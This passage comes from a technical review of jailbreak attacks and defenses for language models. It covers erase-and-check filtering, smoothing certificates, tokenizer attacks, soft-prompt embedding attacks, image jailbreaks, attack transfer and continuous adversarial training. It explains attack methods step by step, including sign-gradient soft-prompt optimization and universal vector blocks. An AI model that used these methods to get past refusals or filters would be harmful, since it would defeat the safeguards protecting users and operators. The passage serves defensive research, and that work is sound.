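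Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. Gradients can't pass through random character edits, so they optimized suffixes against a differentiable substitute for the defense that changes tokens instead of characters. These suffixes did no better than ordinary ones, but the search never measured progress against the real defense. A random search could measure it without gradients by scoring several randomly edited copies of each candidate.

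### Deleting tokens until the attack is gone

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee without assuming anything about how fragile the attack is. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text as safe or harmful. The method runs the filter on the full prompt, then deletes up to d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each deletion. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

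Suppose the filter would flag a harmful request when the request appears alone, and an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the versions is then the original request, so the filter flags it. This protection is important because, when the filter checked only the full prompt, 12 tokens found with GCG reduced its detection rate to zero.

The guarantee is therefore as good as the filter's performance on requests without an attack. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of harmful requests, and a small DistilBERT classifier trained for the purpose flagged all 120 in its test set. With deletions of up to 20 tokens, the method still accepted 97% of safe prompts using the Llama 2 filter and 98% using the DistilBERT classifier. The method does not protect against a rewording that the filter misses, because no deletion restores the original wording.

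The proof also assumes that the suffix starts at a token boundary. If a request ended in "peng" and the suffix began with "uin", Llama 3's tokenizer would split the combined word into "p" and "enguin", so deleting whole tokens could leave "p" but never "peng". The filter would usually still recognize the rest of the request, but the proof would no longer apply.

The number of versions the method has to check depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The figures below are for a 40-token request with 20 added tokens.

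| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,011 |
| Scattered anywhere | More than 4 × 10¹⁵ |

Kumar and colleagues tested the scattered case with at most six deletions, which took 28 seconds per prompt even with the small classifier. More checks also raise the risk of a false alarm. If each check independently had a 0.1% chance of flagging a safe prompt, 21 checks would reject 2% of safe prompts and 1,011 checks would reject 64%. Training the classifier on fragments of safe prompts kept the actual false alarm rate below 2% for single blocks.

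A version that needs less compute checks only a random 30% of the deletions at the end of the prompt. It detected more than 90% of GCG attacks, but it has no guarantee because it may skip the deletion that removes exactly the adversarial text.

### Why embedding certificates miss most token swaps

Erase-and-check covers every 20-token suffix because one of its checks doesn't depend on the suffix. A certificate over a region of embedding space covers a text attack only if the attack's embeddings lie inside the region.

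Randomized smoothing can provide such a certificate. It adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings many times and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and that label appears with probability p, moving the embeddings by a distance of less than σΦ⁻¹(p) cannot change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p = 0.99, the certified radius is 2.33σ.

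Suppose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, each varying independently between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two tokens are then typically 0.02 × √8,192, or about 1.8, apart. With p = 0.99, noise as large as the variation between tokens (σ = 0.02) gives a certified radius of only 0.047. To cover a typical swap, σ would have to be 0.78, which is 39 times as large. Noise that strong would make the text unrecognizable to most models.

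The distance between tokens grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, but the certified radius stays the same. Near-synonyms and variants of the same word may be closer than 1.8, so a certificate might cover a few of those swaps. But the distances combine when an attacker swaps several tokens, and ten typical swaps move the input about 5.7. As noted earlier, added suffixes fall outside the certified region at any radius.

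Adding noise can still be useful without a certificate that covers text. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) uses it as a practical defense against jailbreaks. But stability under random noise is much weaker than stability under attack. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured the difference by changing a model's weights. At a noise level of 0.01, more than 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged, but a small step in the worst direction destroyed it. They prove that smoothing can limit worst-case damage, including damage from changes to the input. Such a limit is useful against text attacks only if it covers changes as large as a token swap.

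Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, derive a bound that counts token edits instead. In a one-layer transformer, k edits have an effect of at most a constant times √k. The constant includes √2, the distance between any two different one-hot vectors, so the bound treats a swap between synonyms the same as one between unrelated words. This solves the problem of coverage, but the constant also depends on the sizes of the model's weight matrices, and bounds of this kind are usually too loose to certify large models.

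### The tokenizer as an attack surface

Geh and colleagues weakened a model's refusals by giving it non-canonical tokenizations of a request without changing the text. Their search examines tokenizations a few edits away from the current one, keeps the one that works best, and repeats.

The attack requires control of the token IDs, so it fails against a service that accepts only strings. If a service has to accept IDs, it can decode them to text and tokenize the text again, which blocks every attack that relies on an unusual split of the text into tokens.

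Steger and colleagues tried to make the model itself robust. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. It scored 94% with canonical tokens, 64% with random splits, and 6.1% with splits chosen by an attack like Geh and colleagues'. The score with random splits was a poor guide to how badly the model could do in the worst case.

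Training the model on random tokenizations as well raised its accuracy under attack to 69.6%, without reducing its accuracy on canonical tokens. Methods that drew uniformly from all splits of a given size made the model more robust than StochasTok did, an earlier method that repeatedly splits a token into two valid tokens. StochasTok can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary.

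These results may not apply to refusals. Some of the trained models did better with random splits than with canonical ones, but that advantage is specific to spelling tasks, where smaller tokens can make the letters in a word easier to identify.

### Hard to find or no longer there?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses of four kinds against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For each defense, the researchers chose whichever approach seemed most promising from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, other automated searches and human attackers. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in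 none.

The defenses were tested differently, so their attack success rates can't be used to rank them. But the results show that a low success rate often reflects a weak test. Nasr and colleagues think gradient attacks on text are still unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly. A defense that stops only GCG may therefore have blocked only one unreliable search. If a search that needs only the model's responses still succeeds, inputs that get past the defense still exist.

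Researchers disagree about how useful it is to make attacks harder to find. Jain and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited resources, so a defense is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day. The value of such a defense depends largely on how often the attacker has to search, and a suffix that works on many requests, like those of Zou and colleagues, needs only one long search.

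## Who can attack through embeddings, and do such attacks transfer?

Defenses such as filters, random edits and token deletion are designed for attacks sent as text. An attacker who can give the model vectors directly avoids both these defenses and the long search over tokens. In 2024, such an attack broke every open model that its designers tried it on. But few attackers can supply vectors directly, and the vectors rarely work on any model except the one they were optimized for.

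### Free vectors after the request

*Soft Prompt Threats* describes the attack in its usual form, which extends a version that Schwinn and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker embeds the request as usual and appends a block of vectors that need not match any token. They choose a target text, such as "Sure, here is a poem about penguins", and compute the token-forcing loss. One backward pass gives the gradient for every number in the block, and all the numbers then move at once:

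e ← e − α · sign(∇L(e))

Here e is the block and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number in e moves by exactly α. The attacker repeats this step and occasionally generates a response to check whether the attack has worked. The model's weights stay the same, the vectors can move any distance, and the attacker never rounds them.

Small changes to many numbers add up to a large effect. Suppose the block has 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, α is 0.001, and a typical gradient entry has a size of 0.01. The first-order estimate of the drop in loss is 81,920 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.8, which is enough to more than double the target's probability in one step. Schwinn and colleagues also succeeded using the plain gradient instead of its sign, but needed about ten times as many steps.

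*Soft Prompt Threats* compares an embedding attack with text attacks on five open models, two of which were also trained with circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts the hidden states behind harmful answers. The embedding attack succeeded on every HarmBench request for all five models and took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average. Three automated text attacks, including GCG, took between 213 and 1,405 seconds, and none succeeded on more than 34.5% of requests for Llama 2 or 23.3% for the models with circuit breaking. The adaptive attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues also reached 100% on the three models without circuit breaking, but it needs a hand-written template for each model and took more than half an hour.

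The researchers scored the embedding attack generously. They checked 20 responses during each run and counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the 20 was harmful.

A single block can also work on many requests. One block optimized on half of the requests succeeded on 91.6% of the other half with Llama 2, and on more than 96% with each of the circuit-breaking models.

### Moving the request's own embeddings

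Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, adjust the embeddings of the request itself instead of appending anything to it. A penalty on the squared distance from the original embeddings keeps the changes small. If the response still contains a typical refusal phrase after 100 steps, the attack starts again from the original embeddings with a longer target, for example one that ends with the start of a numbered list. It makes up to four such passes.

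They compared this attack with three others on four small open models. A response counted as a success only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged it harmful. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and on 320 requests from HarmBench.

| Attack | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the request's embeddings | 71.7–78.7% | 37.5–50.0% |
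| Appending free vectors | 18.1–49.2% | 16.9–39.4% |
| GCG | 8.5–37.5% | 6.9–26.3% |
| BEAST | 4.6–24.6% | 8.1–43.8% |

Appended vectors did far worse here than in the 2024 test, probably in part because the scoring was stricter. With these vectors, 82.7% of Llama 3.2 3B's responses to AdvBench requests contained no refusal phrase, but the judges found only 18.1% harmful. The vectors usually prevented a refusal, but the model then often wrote something useless. Similarly, token attacks can reach a low loss and still fail.

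The new attack's lead may come largely from its repeated passes. After the first pass on AdvBench, it produced responses without refusal phrases less often than the appended vectors did on three of the four models (21.7% against 40.6% on Llama 2, for instance). Refusal phrases are a poor measure of harm, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but the extra passes clearly helped.

Rounding the adjusted embeddings to the nearest tokens returned the original request every time. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the visible prompt doesn't change. But it also means that converting the attack to text leaves only the plain request, which the models' developers trained them to refuse. A small ball around a prompt's embeddings can therefore contain a successful attack even when it contains no other text.

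### What the attack adds for someone with the weights

Anyone who can compute gradients on a model can also fine-tune it, that is, train it further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps gave a success rate of 88.8% on new requests. A universal block of vectors reached the same rate after 9 steps and 91.6% after 20. It also used less memory and needed only the agreeable openings of answers, while fine-tuning needs complete harmful examples.

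This is a modest saving for a malicious owner of the weights, because both methods remove most refusals and fine-tuning is cheap enough that its cost would deter few attackers. The attacked models still wrote fluently, judging by the perplexity of their responses, but the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct.

An embedding attack is more useful to people studying a model, because it leaves the weights unchanged. A fine-tuned model may have learned something from the harmful examples it was trained on, whereas an answer obtained with a short block of vectors comes mostly from what the model already contained. Researchers have used such attacks to recover knowledge that developers had tried to remove, and to estimate quickly how well a model will resist text attacks.

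A model under attack can also write attacks on other models. Given a universal block of vectors, Llama 2 wrote 200 jailbreak prompts in ordinary text for each new request. These prompts had a success rate of 43.6%, while without the vectors the model generally refused to write any. If a request counted as broken when any of its 200 prompts worked, an average prompt might have succeeded only about 0.3% of the time (1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ is 45%). Text attacks that use another model to write their prompts sometimes stall because that model refuses. The vectors remove this obstacle, but so would using a fine-tuned model or one that never refused.

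### Who can send what

The following table lists what different attackers can put into a model, and whether they can compute the gradients that an embedding attack needs.

| Attacker | What they can send | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| User of a text interface | Text, which the tokenizer splits in its usual way | Only if the weights are public |
| Holder of open weights | Any vectors | Yes |
| Client of a server that accepts embeddings | Any vectors in the prompt | Only if the weights are public |
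| Sender of images or audio | Vectors that the model's encoder can produce | Only if the weights are public |

A client who sends embeddings to someone else's server can't fine-tune the model there, so they can't use training in place of an embedding attack. If the model is public, they can optimize the vectors on their own copy and then send them to the server. They might do this because the server's copy has access to private data or can take actions that their own copy can't.

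vLLM, an open program that many organizations use to run language models, supports such requests. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, clients can send embeddings only if the operator starts the server with a particular setting. In the chat interface, they can then mix embeddings with text in any message, and the server adds the usual markers around them. In the older completions interface, the server adds nothing, so the client also has to supply the embeddings of those markers and of any instructions that normally come before the user's message. An attacker using that interface controls the whole prompt.

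Operators have harmless reasons to accept embeddings as input. NVIDIA lists privacy, reuse of stored embeddings for common prompts, and custom processing of prompts before they reach the model. Embeddings give little privacy if they come straight from a public embedding table, because anyone with the table can look up each vector's token. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a setup in which a proxy accepts text, turns it into embeddings and passes them on. Users who can reach the model only through such a proxy have no more freedom than users of a text interface.

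vLLM advises operators to enable the setting only for trusted users. Its stated reason is that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server, and it does not mention jailbreaks. Security notices describe worse problems. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, a malformed set of embeddings could corrupt the server's memory and possibly let the sender run code on it. The developers released a fix in version 0.11.1, but OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), a follow-up notice, points out that this fix only turned the feature off by default. Anyone who turned it on could still have their server crashed. A later version checked the embeddings properly, but until version 0.26.0 a client could get past the check by sending several at the same moment, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026).

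These flaws threaten the server rather than the model's refusals, but they give operators a good reason to keep the feature away from untrusted users. An operator who needs the feature could round each incoming vector to the nearest token before running the model. This would completely undo the attack of Li and colleagues. Stored embeddings of ordinary prompts would still work, but custom embeddings that match no token would not.

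### Images as a way in

Far more people can send a model an image than can send it embeddings. In the systems that Carlini and colleagues attacked, an encoder turns the image into vectors, and a smaller network, the projector, converts them into vectors that the language model can process alongside token embeddings. Adjusting pixels therefore gives an attacker indirect but smooth control over some of the language model's input vectors.

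As described earlier, the image attacks succeeded every time, while text attacks on Vicuna mostly failed. The text experiments covered three models and two positions for the attacker's tokens. The attacker could not touch the marker that opens the model's turn, just as in a real chat service. The better of the two text attacks had these success rates:

| Model | Tokens before the question | Tokens after the question |
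|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with no chat or safety training | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA, trained to chat but not for safety | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training | 6% | 8% |

The low rates must partly reflect how hard the search was, although the right-hand column alone suggests that safety training protected Vicuna. With the tokens before the question, the attack did no better on LLaMA, which had no such training. This supports the inference Carlini and colleagues drew from their brute-force tests, that a failed text attack doesn't show that a model is robust.

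*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) presents an image attack that needs only the image encoder, not the language model's weights. The attack changes a harmless-looking image until the encoder gives it nearly the same vector as some harmful content. Developers often build on a public encoder, so an attacker may have access to it even when the rest of the system is private.

Some newer systems also turn images into discrete tokens. An encoder computes a vector for each token position, and the image tokenizer replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found that this does not give images the same protection as text. The sender controls the pixels before this replacement happens, and a small change to them can push a vector across the border between two codebook entries, which changes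 the token.

Changing each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255 cut the average accuracy of a classifier built on one such tokenizer from 84.1% to zero. Changing an image so that its tokens resembled those of another image also made a language model give a false caption chosen by the attacker. This attack required access to the tokenizer but not to the language model. Training the tokenizer to resist such changes raised accuracy under the 2-step attack to as much as 65.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 6 points.

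Attackers can't do this with a text tokenizer, because it splits characters by fixed rules and has no continuous quantity that a sender could adjust before rounding. A model that takes only discrete tokens can therefore still be open to attacks by gradient descent if the sender has fine control over the tokenizer's input.

### Why the vectors fail on another model

An attacker without access to a model's weights might hope to optimize vectors on one model and send them to another. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain with a simple example why this usually fails. Suppose a network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and computes its output as

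f(x) = w · φ(x)

where w is a fixed vector of weights. We can build a second network that holds the same information in rotated coordinates. If Q is a rotation matrix, the second network's representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw. Its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any text that breaks one of them also breaks the other.

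Suppose the attacker adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ, but the second network's output changes by (Qᵀw) · δ. This equals w · (Qδ), which is how much the first network's output would change if the attacker rotated δ before adding it.

For example, suppose one network represents an input as two numbers and outputs the first. A second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order and outputs the one in second place, so the two networks' outputs match. (Swapping the numbers is a reflection, which the argument also covers.) Adding (3, 0) to both representations raises the first network's output by 3 but leaves the second network's output unchanged.

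With more dimensions, a match by chance becomes less likely. For a given length, the most damaging δ points in the same direction as w. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and this cosine has an average of zero and a variance of 1/H. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

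√(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096 this is 0.012, so the effect on the second network is about 1.2% of the original. The attacker can't reliably make up for this with a vector 80 times as long, because the effect has the wrong sign half the time. The chance that even 10% of the effect carries over is less than 3 in a billion.

The vector δ fails on the second network only because it uses the wrong coordinates. The second network is no more robust than the first, and an attacker who knew Q could send Q⁻¹δ instead and get the full effect. Finding the right coordinates generally requires access to the second network's representations, and someone with that access can usually attack it directly.

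Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the example is much simpler than a language model. Real networks aren't linear after the point of attack, and two separately trained models differ by more than a rotation. They also compute different functions, so text attacks don't transfer perfectly either. For instance, the suffixes that Eddoubi and colleagues made on other models almost never worked on Llama 2.

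### Tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten small image classifiers that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Attacks on pixels worked about as well on new classifiers as on those they were made for, but attacks on the vectors at inner layers usually failed to transfer. Attacks at the first layer transferred best of these, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. Allowing larger changes or optimizing against several classifiers at once didn't help.

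They then attacked eight language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. A soft prompt fits only models whose embeddings have the right length, so they divided the models into three groups, with embeddings of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120 numbers. On each model, they optimized a prefix of 80 vectors to make harmful answers likely across many AdvBench requests. They then placed the same prefix in front of new requests to the other models in the group. Another model rated from 1 to 5 how much harmful help each response gave.

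The prefixes mostly did not increase harmful answers on the other models. They were also unreliable on the models they were made for, where success varied widely among five runs with different random seeds. Some of the failures on other models are therefore weak evidence against transfer, because a prefix that barely works on its own model is unlikely to work on another. But the prefixes that worked well on their own model also failed on the others.

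Image jailbreaks show a similar pattern. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues and Rando and colleagues separately reported that they could not get image jailbreaks to transfer between vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Schaeffer's team had no more success when it optimized an image against eight models at once. Gupta and colleagues tested text suffixes instead. They used GCG to make the suffixes on pairs of models from a suite of 16 vision-language models, then tested them on the other 14. Even for a single suffix, success ranged from 0% to 100% between models. It was higher when the models shared a language model.

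The image result seems to contradict the theory that attacks on input data transfer, since pixels are input data and attacks on them do transfer between classifiers. Gupta and colleagues respond that, once it reaches the language model, an image works more like a change to the model's internal vectors. Each system has its own projector, and after the projector no two systems represented the same images similarly. They proposed this explanation after the failures had been observed, but they also tested it. When they optimized vectors placed after the projector, using only the language model, the attacks did transfer to other systems. The projectors therefore seem to be the main obstacle to transfer.

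The failures to transfer also involved a demanding goal, a single image that makes a model follow any harmful request. Gupta and colleagues note that other teams have made images transfer when the images had meaningful content, or when the aim was generally toxic output or one particular response. An image that resembles harmful content to one encoder may well resemble it to another, since both learned to recognize similar things.

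### When representations line up

Vectors should transfer if two models use nearly the same coordinates, and fine-tuned versions of one model usually do. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies along the way, giving them 13 related models. Soft prompts made on one of these models consistently worked on the others, often as well as on the model they were made on.

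To measure how well the coordinates matched, they ran the same texts through pairs of models and computed the cosine between the hidden states. The cosine was above 0.9 for every pair of related models and below 0.05 for separately developed ones. A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares which texts each model represents as similar, and doesn't change if one model's coordinates are rotated. CKA was above 0.99 for the related models, but it was also close to that for some of the separately developed pairs. Those pairs resemble the example with Q, in which two models organize information in much the same way but in different coordinates.

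Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, and suggest that soft prompts might then transfer widely. The CKA results are a reason to doubt this, because two models can represent the same texts as similar without sharing coordinates, and a soft prompt transfers only if the coordinates match.

Fine-tuned models are a more immediate concern, because many organizations adapt a public model to their own data and keep the new weights private. If such an organization's server accepts embeddings, an attacker could optimize a soft prompt on the public model and send it to the private one. The test models had at most 800 steps of fine-tuning, and longer training might move their coordinates further from the public model's.

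Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility of defending a model by randomly reordering its weights, which would change its coordinates without changing its answers. The new order would be hard to keep secret on a server that accepts embeddings, because legitimate clients would need the reordered embedding table to prepare their prompts. Anyone could then work out the order by comparing that table with the public model's.

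## Does adversarial training on embeddings protect against text attacks?

Few attackers can send vectors to a model, but its developers can, and they can generate an attack on its embeddings in about a second. This speed makes embedding attacks attractive for adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks generated against it during training. Developers hope that a model trained to resist embedding attacks will also resist text attacks. In most tests on jailbreaks it does, even though the only text used in the training is the original requests. In a 2026 test on prompt injection, however, adding embedding attacks to the training did not help.

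### A search inside the training loop

Suppose each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal s. Let B(x) be the set of altered requests that an attacker might send, and let L_θ be a loss that is low when a model with weights θ prefers s to h. Adversarial training tries to solve

min_θ E [ max_{x′ ∈ B(x)} L_θ(x′, h, s) ]

where E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is an attack, a search for the altered request that does the most damage. In practice the attack usually maximizes log p(h | x′), which is the same as minimizing the token-forcing loss for h. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered requests. Developers often add a loss on harmless conversations, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

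Each update of the weights can make old attacks ineffective and new ones possible, so the attack has to run again for the next batch. This takes a lot of compute if B(x) consists of text. A full GCG run takes 256,000 loss evaluations for a single request. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the fastest gradient-based attacks at about one minute of GPU time per example. At that rate, attacking each of the paper's 19,157 training examples once would take about 319 GPU-hours.

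### Lessons from text classifiers

Generating the attacks once and training on that fixed collection takes less compute than generating new ones throughout training. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, measured how much compute this saves and how much robustness it loses. They trained BERT to classify film reviews and attacked it by replacing up to 10% of the words with synonyms. The training attack tried up to 1,000 versions of each review and could return to an earlier version if later edits didn't bring it closer to fooling the model. They also tested FreeLB, a 2020 method that perturbs the embeddings during training, for comparison.

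| Training | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 1× |
| Perturbed embeddings (FreeLB) | 62.5% | 1.8× |
| Eight random rewordings per review | 60.9% | 8× |
| Searched rewordings, generated once | 54.3% | 60× |
| Searched rewordings, renewed throughout | 78.9% | 271× |

Training on the fixed collection did worse than training on random rewordings, which need no search. Renewing the attacks made the search worthwhile, but training took 271 times as long. The test used the same search as the training, which favours the classifier in the last row. However, that classifier also reached 81.9% against a genetic search that was not used in its training, compared with 54.1% for the ordinary classifier.

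Perturbing embeddings during training produced a large improvement in robustness for little extra computation. It helped less on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, where it raised accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 55.8%, compared with 68.7% for training on freshly generated text attacks. Ivgi and Berant note that earlier work on embedding perturbations had improved ordinary accuracy without making classifiers more robust.

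### How CAT and CAPO work

Xhonneux and colleagues applied the low-compute method to chatbots in 2024. They proposed two versions, continuous adversarial training (CAT) and continuous adversarial preference optimization (CAPO). Both replace B(x) with a ball around each of the request's embeddings and attack each batch in the same way.

1. Start from the embeddings e of the request.
2. Compute the gradient of log p(h) and move the embeddings a small step in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely.
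3. If the total change δᵢ at any position is longer than the radius ε, shorten it to ε.
4. After a few such steps, update the model's weights so that it prefers the refusal at the perturbed embeddings.

A ten-step attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes per batch of requests. In one later test with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, CAT took 13 to 17 minutes in total.

The two versions differ in the loss used for the weight update. For a harmless instruction u with a good answer v, CAT minimizes

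−α log [ p_θ(s | e + δ) / p_θ(h | e + δ) ] − log p_θ(v | u)

where α sets the weight of the safety term. That term has no minimum, because the model can always make the harmful answer even less likely. Implementations therefore cut the term off at a threshold, and the harmless conversations counteract the pressure to refuse.

CAPO instead compares the model with p₀, the original model before this training, and minimizes

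( log [ p_θ(s | e + δ) / p₀(s | e) ] − log [ p_θ(h | e + δ) / p₀(h | e) ] − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.25, for example, the target margin 1/(2β) is 2, so the loss is zero when the trained model under attack favours the refusal e² (about 7.4) times as strongly as the original model did without an attack. Going further raises the loss, so CAPO has a built-in stopping point and uses no harmless conversations.

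### Fewer jailbreaks, worse answers

Xhonneux and colleagues tested both methods on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They report that the models resisted the text attacks GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN much better and remained as useful. Other researchers later confirmed the protection but found a greater loss of utility.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* tests CAT on six models with a radius of 0.05. The attacks covered 100 harmful requests, and the researchers sent each attack prompt five times. Another model judged answer quality by comparing the tested models' answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons each tested model won, adjusted for answer length.

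| Model | GCG success, before → after | PAIR success, before → after | Answer quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |

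CAT lowered the success of GCG and PAIR on every model, even though PAIR rewrites requests completely, so its prompts don't resemble perturbed requests. But answer quality also fell on every model. Apart from Llama 3, which resisted GCG fairly well from the start, the models that kept more of their quality also tended to stay more vulnerable to GCG. Some of the protection may therefore come from the loss of quality, because a model that answers ordinary instructions badly will also give less useful harmful answers, but six models are too few to estimate how much.

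Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage because the model only has to pick an option. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) tested a published CAT version of Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. Attacks succeeded 5.0% of the time on average, compared with 85.6% for the original model. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 56.0%, compared with 59.1% for the original. The published version answered 97.5% of a set of harmless questions, but when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training, their version answered 90%.

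In their tests, neither CAT nor CAPO was better on every model. On Mistral, average attack success was 10.0% after CAT and 44.1% after CAPO. On Llama 2, it was 10.6% after CAT and nearly zero after CAPO.

### The ball contains no other text

CAT's balls have a radius of 0.05, which is far too small to contain the text attacks, so the containment rule does not explain CAT's success against them. In the earlier example, where embeddings have 4,096 numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, two tokens are typically about 1.8 apart, or 36 times the radius.

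Closely related tokens could be much nearer to each other than that. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) perturbed the embeddings of texts from six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B, and each embedding stayed closest to its original token. This is weak evidence about CAT, because their perturbations moved each token by at most 0.0075 on average. It is more informative that each perturbed embedding's cosine similarity to its original token was at least 0.073 higher than to any other token. By trigonometry, every other token must then be at least 0.37 times the embedding's length away. If the 3,072 numbers in each of this model's embeddings also have a standard deviation of 0.02, that length is about 1.1 and the distance is at least 0.4, eight times CAT's radius.

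So the balls almost certainly contain no text but the request itself, and the protection must have another source.

### Explanations for the wider protection

One plausible explanation is that the size of a perturbation at the input is the wrong measure of its effect. A tiny perturbation in the worst direction can disturb the later layers as much as a large one in a less damaging direction. Training on small perturbations may therefore expose the model to some of the hidden states that text attacks produce. A model that learns to refuse in those states may also refuse when an adversarial suffix causes similar ones. Researchers could check this by comparing hidden states under the two kinds of attack. Other training methods perturb the hidden states directly.

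The in-context-learning paper offers a mathematical explanation for a much simpler model. This model is a single attention layer without softmax, preceded by an embedding matrix W. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a linear problem, pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w · xᵢ for some unknown w, and the model must predict y for a new x. In training, the attacker can move each example's embedding by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead changes each of the last M examples by up to ρ before W embeds them.

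The theorem bounds the model's expected squared error under the test attack. Leaving out constant factors, it is at most

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

Here the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε makes the bound smaller, so training against moved embeddings can protect against changed inputs.

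According to its formula, the trained model multiplies the correct prediction by 1/(1 + ε²) when inputs are single numbers with a variance of 1, the prompt is long, and W is fixed at 1. With ε = 1, this halves both the effect of an attack on the examples and the size of correct predictions. The model becomes more robust by responding less to its input, which would fit the loss of answer quality in real models.

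This theorem supports only limited conclusions about jailbreaks. The test inputs are vectors that the attacker can vary smoothly, so the proof links one continuous space to another and doesn't cover discrete tokens. The attacker also changes existing examples instead of adding new ones. The proof replaces the training loss with a simpler upper bound, and showing that a small ε leaves a model vulnerable would require a lower bound on the test error. At the radius used on real models, the predicted effect may be tiny. If σ_min is 1, an ε of 0.05 raises the denominator from 1 to only 1.000006, although the omitted constants could make the effect larger.

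The bound suggests that W should have neither very large nor very small singular values, so the paper adds their variance to CAT's loss as a penalty. The results are mixed. On Vicuna, answer quality rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with almost no loss of quality. On Llama 3, quality fell from 45.7% to 29.7% and BEAST succeeded more often.

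These results also don't show that the penalty caused the gains. The version with the penalty used a smaller weight on the safety term (an α of 0.1 instead of 0.5), which by itself could explain why Vicuna answered better and resisted attacks less. Changing the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 had no clear effect on quality or robustness. The paper suggests that the optimizer's rescaling of gradients cancels much of the change.

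### Covering more of the text

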